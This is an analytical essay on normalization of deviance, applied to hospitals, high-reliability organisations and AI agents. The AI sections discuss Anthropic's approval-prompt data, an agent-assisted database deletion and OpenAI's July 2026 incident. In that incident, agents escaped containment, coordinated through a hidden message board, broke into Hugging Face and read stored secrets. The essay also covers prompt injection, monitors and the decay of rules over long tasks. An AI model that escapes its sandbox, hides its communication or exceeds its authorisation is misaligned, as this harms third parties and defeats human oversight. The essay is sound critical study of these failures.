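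Many Ontario teams may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The province required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist, and almost all the large community hospitals later reported 99 or 100 per cent use. In the eight-hospital study, staff had training, a local leader and visits from the researchers, yet they carried out all six tracked safety steps for only 56.7 per cent of patients, up from 34.2 per cent. The Ontario and eight-hospital figures measure different things, but the gap between them suggests that Ontario's figure counted completed forms. Urbach and colleagues note that the only other studies with benefits as large as those in the eight hospitals included team training or a wider set of safety measures.

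Two findings count against this interpretation. Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, 97 used an educational programme or other special effort to introduce the checklist. Hospitals that adopted it early, and were presumably keener, did no better than the rest.

The first study may also have overestimated the benefit. It had no control group, so other improvements at the same hospitals could have contributed. The researchers also told each local leader where the hospital was falling short, which might have helped even without a checklist. In the richer hospitals, the fall in deaths from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent was not statistically significant.

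The checklist may also have had less to add in Ontario than in the eight-hospital study, where none of the hospitals had previously held formal team briefings and two had not routinely monitored patients' blood oxygen during operations. Ontario's figures also included many low-risk operations, about 60 per cent of which did not require a hospital stay.

All three explanations could be partly true. The published compliance rates cannot separate them because they do not show whether the team stopped and talked, just as the gas plant operator's signed sheet did not show whether he had taken four minutes or ten. Someone would have to watch a sample of operations and record what the team did.

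### Can any organisation keep its standards for decades?

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* argues that some accidents are inevitable in systems such as nuclear plants, even if nobody cuts corners. People on the spot need freedom to work out what is happening when parts of the system interact in unexpected ways, but failures that spread quickly require strict central rules and immediate obedience. A nuclear plant needs both, and Perrow thought that no organisation could provide both at once. He concluded that society should abandon the most dangerous of these systems.

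A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to run hazardous operations safely, among them air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They found great technical skill, stable processes and a high priority on safety. In answer to Perrow, they argued that a carrier's crew can follow rank and routine in quiet periods, then defer to whoever knows most when trouble starts. Karl Weick and colleagues later listed five habits of these "high-reliability organisations": they worry about failure, resist simple explanations, pay attention to front-line work, prepare to recover from surprises, and defer to expertise.

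The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of close calls in the records, and organisations with reasons to play them down, although decades without an accidental detonation had seemed to support the optimists. He also argued that backup systems can reduce safety by adding complexity and encouraging people to take more risks.

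The dispute is hard to settle with accident records. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations for their good records, but other organisations may have had the same habits and failed. Perrow's side can answer any clean record by saying that the accident has not happened yet, and their opponents can answer any accident by saying that the organisation had stopped being highly reliable. To find out whether standards last, researchers would have to follow the same organisations for decades and measure how well they maintained their safeguards.

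The history of air traffic control at Washington gives some support to both sides. The controllers who kept proposing changes to the helicopter route had several of the habits Weick describes, but the FAA officials who could have moved the route did not defer to them.

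## Which lessons have been applied to organisations that build and use AI agents?

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a command line, a browser or a database to carry out tasks in several steps. He argued in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* that companies treat the output of these models as reliable when it isn't. A model does not always follow its instructions, and attackers can hide their own instructions in a web page or file that it reads, which is called prompt injection. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so organisations relax their checks or stop supervising the agent.

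The programmer Simon Willison, who had been worrying about this for some time, quoted the essay on his blog and asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused economic harm that made headlines (Willison, 2025). A lack of successful attacks is also weaker evidence of safety than a lack of accidents, because attackers can wait until agents have access to something worth stealing.

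### How carefully do people read approval prompts?

Companies that make agents can check whether users become less careful, because the software records what users approve. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, by default asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97 per cent.

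Neither figure proves carelessness. If 97 out of 100 commands are harmless, someone who studies every command will also approve 97. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent showed them before starting work, so they were still reading at least some of them. However, people can reject a plan because it is clumsy as well as because it is dangerous.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with commands it knew to be dangerous. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

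The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database. The fall during sessions might also partly reflect which testers remained, if those who reached 50 prompts tended to be the fastest clickers. But even early on, about five out of six approved the dangerous command. The operators at the gas plant saw one compressor start each morning, whereas Anthropic says developers may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, which gives a habit far more chances to form.

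### More trust or less care?

Users can also let the agent run without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people who had reached 750 sessions.

This could be justified trust. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Many mistakes can also be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent, and Anthropic took this as a sign that they were still watching.

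The rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily mean that people became more watchful. Once they turn off approval for each step, they can no longer stop the agent by refusing and have to interrupt it instead. In a large sample, people made 32 per cent of interruptions to supply missing context or corrections, and 17 per cent because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Rising success rates don't show how often an agent would delete the wrong database.

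If the trust were justified, people would give agents more freedom on harmless work and keep checking dangerous work. Their settings suggest that many do not make this distinction. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude Code run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules, such as permission to run anything in Python, were so broad that Anthropic considered them practically the same as allowing every command. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

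Someone who writes such a rule has at least made a decision. Clicking "approve" without reading is closer to procedural drift, because the written procedure stays in force and the record shows a person approving every action. The signed sheets at the compressor created a similar record.

### Losing the ability to step in

A bored reviewer might recover after a break, but a loss of skill may last longer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. The paper builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation, which she called an irony of automation, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is to take over when it fails. Developers who review an agent's code instead of writing their own can become so unfamiliar with the code that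 they struggle to fix simple faults, and beginners may never learn enough to judge it.

Speakers at a 2024 workshop had similar concerns, according to the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). David Bates of Harvard feared that people would watch AI less closely as it became more accurate. Melissa Valentine of Stanford described a study in which automation left fewer people with the experience to know when to intervene.

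Mitchell and her co-authors also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies train models partly on people's reactions to their output. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and a company counts approvals as successes, training will favour output that is easy to approve, making it even harder for the next reviewers to stay alert. This loop had no equivalent at NASA, because the O-rings did not change in response to the people inspecting them. But the loop is a hypothesis, and most of the paper's evidence comes from older kinds of automation, users' own reports and early studies of chatbots. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue within a session but provides no evidence about skills lost over months.

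Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, take regular breaks and sometimes do the work without AI. People who benefit from an agent's output should not approve it. Managers could also plant known errors, as Anthropic did, and give reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge performance. There is also early evidence that people dislike tools that make them rely less on AI.

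### Work that managers do not see

*Common reverberations of introducing AI* (Allspaw, 2026) describes how a company can miss these problems until something breaks. Allspaw uses a pattern that David Woods and Sidney Dekker observed when organisations introduced complicated technology. People work around its faults, which hides them from everyone else, and after a failure managers blame human error.

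In one of his examples, developers learn not to let an agent change the login code, and to check that every software package it mentions exists. They keep these rules in their own notes and settings. Managers see only that the team produces more code, so they expect more, and the developers start to skim the agent's work. When a security flaw gets through, managers say the developer should have caught it. Banning informal practices would make matters worse here, because the developers were using their private rules to catch faults that nobody else was looking for.

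Allspaw made up his examples to be plausible, so they are not evidence of how common the pattern is. But researchers observed similar behaviour in the nurses who typed in barcode numbers. Some reporting on software companies also fits the pattern. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, that people were relying on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether", although this is one person's impression of a very large company.

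The coder in Nolan's headline is Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses. He gave his own account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026). On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. He put it in the same setup as his course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had recommended keeping the two separate.

The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud services according to a file listing what already exists. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform began to build everything again. He noticed the long list of new services, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old file across, but did not notice the agent replace the current file with it. The agent then proposed deleting the duplicates through Terraform, and Grigorev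 agreed because this seemed logical. The file now described the course platform, so the command erased the platform, two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

The backups were supposed to be a separate layer of protection, but the same command deleted them and the database. Grigorev had never fully tested whether he could restore a backup. He wrote that treating Terraform's steps as something he could delegate had "removed the last safety layer". He describes only one evening and doesn't explain how he came to delegate so much, so his account documents a series of shortcuts but not necessarily drift. An approval prompt might not have prevented the deletion, since he had seen the agent's proposal and agreed with it.

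Afterwards he stopped letting agents run Terraform and began reviewing every plan himself. He also turned on deletion protection and set up a daily job that restores a backup and checks that it can be read. The deletion protection and the daily job will keep working if his attention slips again, but the manual reviews may not.

### Normalization inside AI companies

Companies that develop AI models face a different version of the problem, because they decide which tests a model must pass and whether to release it. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) compare these companies with the organisations behind the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters. They identify four mechanisms that they believe operated before those disasters and now operate in AI development.

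| Mechanism | Evidence from AI development | Proposed remedies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production pressure | Companies race to release models first, and governments treat AI as a matter of national security | Safety staff who can stop a release and do not report to the managers under pressure to ship |
| False assurance from past success | Companies treat good test scores and earlier releases without disaster as evidence of safety | Fresh safety evidence for each new generation of models, and exercises in which staff imagine a failure and work out what led to it |
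| Structural secrecy | Safety and product teams work separately, and departing researchers have complained that products came first | Written replies to safety objections, and reports to people outside the company |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies | Outside evaluators who do not depend on the companies for money or access |

The evidence for production pressure shows that companies compete, but not that competition has changed their safety decisions. Barkett and colleagues say that people arguing for caution now carry the burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers did. Three of the four works they cite for this were published between 2014 and 2018, well before companies began selling AI agents. An account of a particular release that managers approved over a documented objection would be much better evidence.

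The researchers' resignations fit Perrow's view at least as well as Vaughan's. When a researcher resigns because managers put products first, the managers may have understood the objection and overruled it. If so, better communication inside the company would not help much, and the proposal to let safety staff stop a release becomes more important.

"Erosion" is also a doubtful word for AI oversight, since it implies that strong independent oversight once existed. The FAA had regulated aircraft for decades before it delegated so much of its work to Boeing. Barkett and colleagues, however, call AI governance "embryonic", which suggests that AI companies have always done most of their own checking. If so, the lack of independent oversight may be just as dangerous as its erosion, but it would not be a case of drift.

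The evidence for false assurance is somewhat firmer. Models have passed tests and then behaved in worrying ways that the tests were not designed to detect. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation. These cases show that passing a test is weak evidence of safety, though companies may know this and also rely on other evidence.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions they describe are consistent with normalization but do not prove it. They chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that the cases cannot show how often such conditions end in failure. They also rely on Sedlar's review as consistent evidence from every industry it covered, despite how the review selected its papers.

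### Do safety rules follow evidence or competition?

When a company loosens a safety rule, it may have learned that the rule was unnecessary or grown used to a risk. Barkett and colleagues propose a partial way to tell these apart by studying many revisions of companies' published policies. The changes should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, but if they are normalizing risk, the changes should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and the rules should become more permissive over time.

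The test can be tried on a small case, Anthropic's change to Claude Code's default setting. The change matters less than a policy on which models a company will release, but Anthropic published its dates, reasons and data. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans ran in "auto mode" by default. In this mode, users no longer have to approve each action. Instead, a classifier checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

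It is hard to say whether the rule became looser, because Anthropic removed a human check but added an automated one. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment (89 per cent), while the testers blocked 143. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a model classified 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval as containing serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This second comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work in each.

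Keeping the human check as well would have added little, because the testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They should have stopped about 16 if the two checks had failed independently, so people apparently tended to miss the same commands as the classifier.

The change therefore followed new safety information. It also had commercial advantages, which Anthropic stated openly. Users wanted fewer interruptions, and business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25 per cent more proposed code changes. The announcement also included a safety comparison with a rival product from OpenAI. The test assumes that safety and competition will favour different decisions, but here they favoured the same one.

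Anthropic's standard of comparison also changed. When it introduced auto mode, the classifier had missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic wrote then that switching was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action. By August, it was comparing auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts. Alaska Airlines had shifted its baseline in a similar way when it extended its greasing intervals. But Anthropic had measured current practice and found that careful review was rare, so comparing auto mode with an ideal reviewer would have meant comparing it with a safeguard that few users had.

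In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps and said it had used its findings to strengthen the feature across all its products. However, the data it published covered only Claude Code. People who use an agent for email or documents may face different risks from programmers, and may find mistakes harder to undo. The extension looks like learning if Anthropic has similar evidence for the other apps, but more like the false assurance that Barkett and colleagues describe if it relied mainly on the feature's success in Claude Code.

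One revision is not enough to show which explanation is right, and a larger study would have to account for coincidences in timing. If a company's rivals made 12 important releases a year at random times, nearly two-thirds of its policy changes would come within 30 days after one of those releases by chance alone. Researchers would need many revisions from several companies, and they should decide in advance what counts as a competitive event. Whoever judges whether a rule became looser should not know what happened in the weeks before the change.

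### How far does the comparison hold?

NASA had an original design standard for the O-rings, so anyone could later see how far the agency had moved from it. An AI company often writes its first standard while already selling the product, and its existing practice may become the standard. Outsiders then have no earlier figure, such as Alaska Airlines' 700 hours, to compare it with, but they can compare the company's practice with its earlier promises.

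It is also harder to say what counts as a failure by an agent. Engineers could measure O-ring erosion in inches, but people may disagree about whether a user who told an agent to tidy up a proposed code change authorised it to overwrite the code's shared history. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had consented to. The experiment with planted commands shows that companies can measure some failures clearly, so this difficulty does not excuse them from measuring those.

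AI products also change much faster than shuttles or refineries. A clean record therefore goes out of date sooner, since it may describe a model that nobody uses any more. Fast change can also help users, because a company can add a safeguard for everyone within days. Researchers have trouble keeping up with these changes. For example, Anthropic published its study of users' approval habits in February 2026 and replaced the default behind those habits six months later.

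People in AI companies are unusually aware of these dangers, but awareness helps only if it can change decisions. Barkett and colleagues accept that the field has more safety researchers and more published work on possible failures than NASA or Boeing had at a comparable stage. Anthropic published the figures that show how poorly its own approval prompts worked. But NASA's engineers also knew about the O-rings and wrote memos about them. A company that advertises its concern for safety may find it easier to publish a warning than to delay a product.

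### Learning from incidents

Outsiders often cannot find out what part AI played in a failure. Nolan reports that after a series of outages at Amazon in early 2026, an internal document listed changes made with the help of generative AI as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that someone deleted this reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI and AI had not caused it. People without access to Amazon's records cannot tell whether the deletion corrected a mistake or hid a problem.

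Barkett and colleagues propose two remedies from aviation. One is an independent investigator like the NTSB, which would publish its findings in full. The other is a confidential, no-fault reporting system like NASA's ASRS. Reports could warn one company about another's near misses, a warning that came too late for TWA Flight 514. But ASRS works best for events people recognise as mistakes, and a developer who approves 200 prompts without reading them has probably not noticed anything to report. Companies could also discourage reporting unintentionally. At the 2024 workshop, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that rewarding people for having no accidents can lead them not to report the ones they do have.

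Automatic records would fill part of this gap. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on a system that aviation investigators use to trace accidents through several levels, from an organisation's practices down to an individual's error. It sorts the causes of agent incidents into system factors, such as training; contextual factors, such as a malicious web page; and errors in how the agent understood or carried out the task. In Grigorev's case, the missing file and the agent's broad permissions were contextual factors, and confusing the course platform with the duplicates was an error of understanding.

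Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain enough detail for this kind of analysis, because companies report voluntarily and leave out sensitive material. Ezell and colleagues want developers and the companies that use their agents to keep logs of what an agent did, documentation of the system and information about its tools, which investigators could request after an incident. The logs might include the agent's written reasoning and a user's browsing history, so investigators would have to protect people's privacy.

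Investigators looking for drift would also need records from the months before an incident, including how users' permissions had widened and how long people had spent on each approval. Investigators at Bedford got this kind of history from flight recorders, whereas a reporting system would have depended on the two pilots to report themselves.

Companies would still have to interpret the records. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a software company, the classifier had blocked something in about 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May, and calls this evidence that it is "doing real work". Some of those blocks may have prevented harm, which would make them near misses, but others were probably false alarms. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. At that rate, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least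 one false alarm. Gusto would have to examine a sample of the blocked actions to find out how often its agents had been about to do something dangerous.

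## Was the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 a case of drift?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen several warning signs over the previous six weeks, but the company let the tests continue or restarted them. This resembles NASA's handling of the O-rings, although OpenAI had far less time to get used to the problem.

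### What OpenAI's staff saw and decided

The fullest account of these decisions is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026.

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents using the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an evaluation in which agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
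| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents put a shared internal service out of action, and responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in | Staff took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it with tighter controls |
| 7 July | No new warning | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
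| 19–20 July | Another alert led responders to the agents and then to the link with Hugging Face | Staff began stopping the evaluations and told Hugging Face |

The agents had regained internet access by early on 8 July, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI therefore took about a week to find out what they had done. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported stopping all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

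OpenAI wrote that on 5 July the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet its staff had already twice come across agents using a message board, in late May and eight days before the leaders dealt with the outage.

OpenAI described its responsibility in two ways on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. In a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have", which comes closer to admitting a mistake.

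### The case for drift

OpenAI's staff investigated the warnings of 27 June and 5 July, but neither investigation led them to question whether the tests were safe to run. The June alert may have been easier to dismiss because the agents' task was to find and exploit security flaws, so responders could have taken signs of hacking as the test working normally. This is a guess, since OpenAI gave no reason for the on-call advice in its report.

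The leaders did not know about the message board, which fits what Vaughan called structural secrecy at NASA, since the warning could get lost without anyone hiding it. OpenAI later wrote that this kind of behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it could take several specialist teams. A security responder could see a compromised service without knowing that researchers had watched agents communicate through it six weeks earlier.

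OpenAI then resumed work after a partial repair. Its staff blocked the route that the agents had used to gain administrator access and removed the shared credentials. Rebuilding the service also happened to wipe the message board. But within about a day of the restart, the agents found another way to the internet, and they set up a new board. The repair had fixed the fault that caused an outage, but not the larger problem that agents kept looking for ways out.

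There is also evidence of production pressure. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times, reports that two employees warned top executives months before the incident. The investigation's opening, reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), describes emails in which they worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said OpenAI added no security measures as a result. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

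If the emails are as described, they support Perrow's emphasis on power as much as Vaughan's emphasis on culture, because the executives had heard the objection and had the authority to overrule it.

### The case against drift

About six weeks passed between the late-May observation and the restart on 7 July, whereas NASA accepted O-ring damage for more than four years and Alaska Airlines stretched its greasing interval over 11 years. But the number of decisions matters more than the number of weeks, and an AI company can run thousands of agents in the time NASA took to prepare one launch. The published timeline still contains only three occasions before the intrusion when staff could have stopped the tests or kept them stopped, which is too few to show that their standards were slipping.

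The response on 5 July is also evidence against normalization. Staff opened a security incident, took the service offline and told the software's vendor about the flaw. They would have been less likely to do this if they had come to accept break-ins as normal. Instead, they seem to have misjudged the size of the problem.

OpenAI called the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it updated over several months, OpenAI wrote that it had first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. It later traced the intrusion to models using unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks.

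Others dispute how new this was. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay on AI policy, argues that people had ignored nearly all of the many warning signs from the previous nine months. OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki site earlier in 2026, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters reported it. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) closely compares those events with the ones in July. The people who restarted the evaluations had less excuse for being surprised if they already knew about the wiki, but the takeover is little evidence of their judgement on 7 July if OpenAI discovered it afterwards.

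The last objection is that drift happens without a decision, but OpenAI switched off some safeguards on purpose. It ran the tests without the filters that normally stop customers from using a model for hacking, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do.

This explains the missing filters better than the missing monitors. A filter that blocks dangerous actions would spoil a test of dangerous abilities, but a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person need not interfere until that person steps in. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI knew what the agents had done when it improved its monitoring. Still,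 it suggests that OpenAI could have kept some useful protection without spoiling the test.

The filters were off and there were no monitors, so containing the agents depended largely on the test environment. OpenAI had tested that environment, but the agents found previously unknown flaws. Ramesh (2026) reports in *When the sandbox won't hold* that Daniel Alabi of the University of Illinois criticised the company for relying on an assessment made at the start of the test. Alabi argued that staff should reassess a long task each time the agent gains a new ability or tool. His point resembles the problem with clean records, because a test environment that contained one model may not contain a more persistent one.

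### Neglected precautions or eroded ones?

AI safety researchers have mostly treated the incident as a failure to give models the right aims, while security specialists have mostly blamed missing precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle position. They agree with the security specialists that OpenAI protected itself poorly, and argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the incident. But they don't think those methods will be enough for more capable agents, so they also want more research, better tools and organisational changes that make companies use the tools.

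If they are right about the known methods, the attack's novelty is a weaker defence. A company can be surprised by what its agents do and still have had good reason to watch them. OpenAI's own finding about its monitors supports this.

Their analysis fits neglect better than drift, though. They write that companies have put too little emphasis on control, which does not imply that the companies once had good controls and let them decay. They also admit that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a model's release. They think standards for how AI companies govern themselves should be one of the main ways to slow development to a safer pace. Such standards would at least give a baseline for measuring later drift.

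Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that the agents were not the main cause. They describe 64 days of operational failures, from the first observation on 26 May to the final shutdown on 29 July, and want investigators to start with managers' decisions. They warn that talk of rogue agents helps OpenAI defend itself. Calling the incident "drift" could also help the company if it made the restart on 7 July sound like something that happened to OpenAI rather than a decision.

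Some of their wording goes further than the published facts. They write that OpenAI "overrode" the June alert, but the technical report describes advice from on-call staff after an investigation. They also write that OpenAI deliberately loosened its rules for certain workloads. OpenAI reported that its restrictions varied between workloads, which does not show that the rules loosened over time.

On the published facts, structural secrecy describes the incident better than procedural drift does. Staff had important information that the people handling the outage lacked. Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI used to run these tests more carefully and gradually stopped.

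### Which records would settle it?

OpenAI's internal records could change that judgement. The most useful would be from before May 2026, because drift is a change over time.

| Record | What would suggest drift | What would suggest another explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules for stopping an evaluation | Staff had to stop a test after unauthorised internet access, but had got used to carrying on | No such rule existed |
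| Earlier alerts from similar tests | Staff stopped fewer tests over time, although the alerts were just as serious | Alerts were rare, or staff responded as they always had |
| Use of monitors | OpenAI had once monitored these evaluations and let the practice lapse | It had never monitored them |
| Messages about the decisions of 27 June and 7 July | Staff argued that similar behaviour had done no harm before | Staff missed the danger, or managers understood it and put the release date first |

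OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test. The old rules may therefore have been vague, in which case there may have been no firm procedure to drift from.

Outside researchers have seen little of this material. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on behalf of METR, a group that evaluates AI models. They read about 1,300 records of agents' work, mostly with the help of AI. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, which began on 26 June, a month after its staff first saw the disallowed activity. Nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later, so the researchers could say little about how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings. OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were also outside their scope.

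The three researchers took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that they had noted any removals important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that, while drafting, they were conscious of not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. The account of who knew what therefore comes largely from OpenAI, although it hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings.

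OpenAI did not have to publish this much, as Platformer pointed out. It also let the METR team return twice for more data. But according to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to have far more access, including complete records, the models and interviews with staff. Interviews would help most with the question of drift, because the agents' records cannot show why a person let a test continue.

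Public authorities may get further because they can demand documents. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena by late August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Investigators could compare the emails about monitoring with the decision to restart. European rules may help less because their reporting duties may not cover a model a company uses only internally, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

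### What OpenAI changed

By late August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a type of training, for the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also begun to require monitoring of the agents' reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. Monitoring mattered during training as well as testing because OpenAI had found that training sometimes rewarded agents for unintended methods.

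OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to carry on, who must show that it is safe to do so. Once the system pages them, responders have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. At the Challenger teleconference, by contrast, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was not ready.

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. If someone had been paged immediately and had paused the tests after 30 minutes, the agents would have lost access about two hours before they read the secrets. The rule could still weaken if false alarms become common and tired staff start dismissing them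 in the first minute. OpenAI could watch for this by recording how long responders take and later checking a sample of dismissed alerts.

The effect of one change on oversight is less clear. In August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Critics feared this would dilute safety work. The change could also bring that work closer to the teams building the models, but people in those teams may have more reason to keep to a release date.

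In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI had also introduced safety cases, which set out the evidence that a model is safe enough for its next use. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The offshore gas venting happened despite a safety case, so OpenAI's reviewers will need to check that the conditions described in each safety case still hold after they approve it.

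OpenAI had another containment failure in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In July, it had resumed its cybersecurity evaluations two days after discovering an administrator-level break-in. The longer pause suggests that OpenAI had become more cautious, although by September it was also under investigation.

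## Do AI agents themselves accumulate shortcuts?

The agents that OpenAI's staff were testing already had habits, some of them learned in training, whether or not the staff themselves had drifted from procedure before July 2026.

An agent can pick up a shortcut in three ways. It can build on what it did earlier in the same task. It can find the shortcut in notes, shared files or other agents' work left over from previous tasks. Training can also change the underlying model so that it takes the shortcut more readily from the start. In the first two cases the model stays the same, so a fresh copy that never sees the earlier work will not have the habit.

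### Within one long task

Before each step, a language model reads a record of the task, which includes the user's rules, its tool results and its own earlier steps. As the task goes on, the rules make up a smaller share of that record. If the agent skipped a check at step 20 and nothing went wrong, then at step 80 the record contains an example of doing the job without the check. Software also summarises the record when it gets too long. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, warns that a summary can silently drop a safety rule.

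*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents stop following rules during long but routine debugging sessions. Mistral Large 3, Nemotron Super 120B and Qwen 3.5 397B increasingly broke a rule against using bullet points, but almost always followed a rule to start with a status line. Someone who checked only for the status line would have thought the agents were still following instructions. A fourth model, Gemma 4 31B, almost never broke a rule in 363 trials. All the rules concerned formatting, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would start ignoring a rule against deleting customer records.

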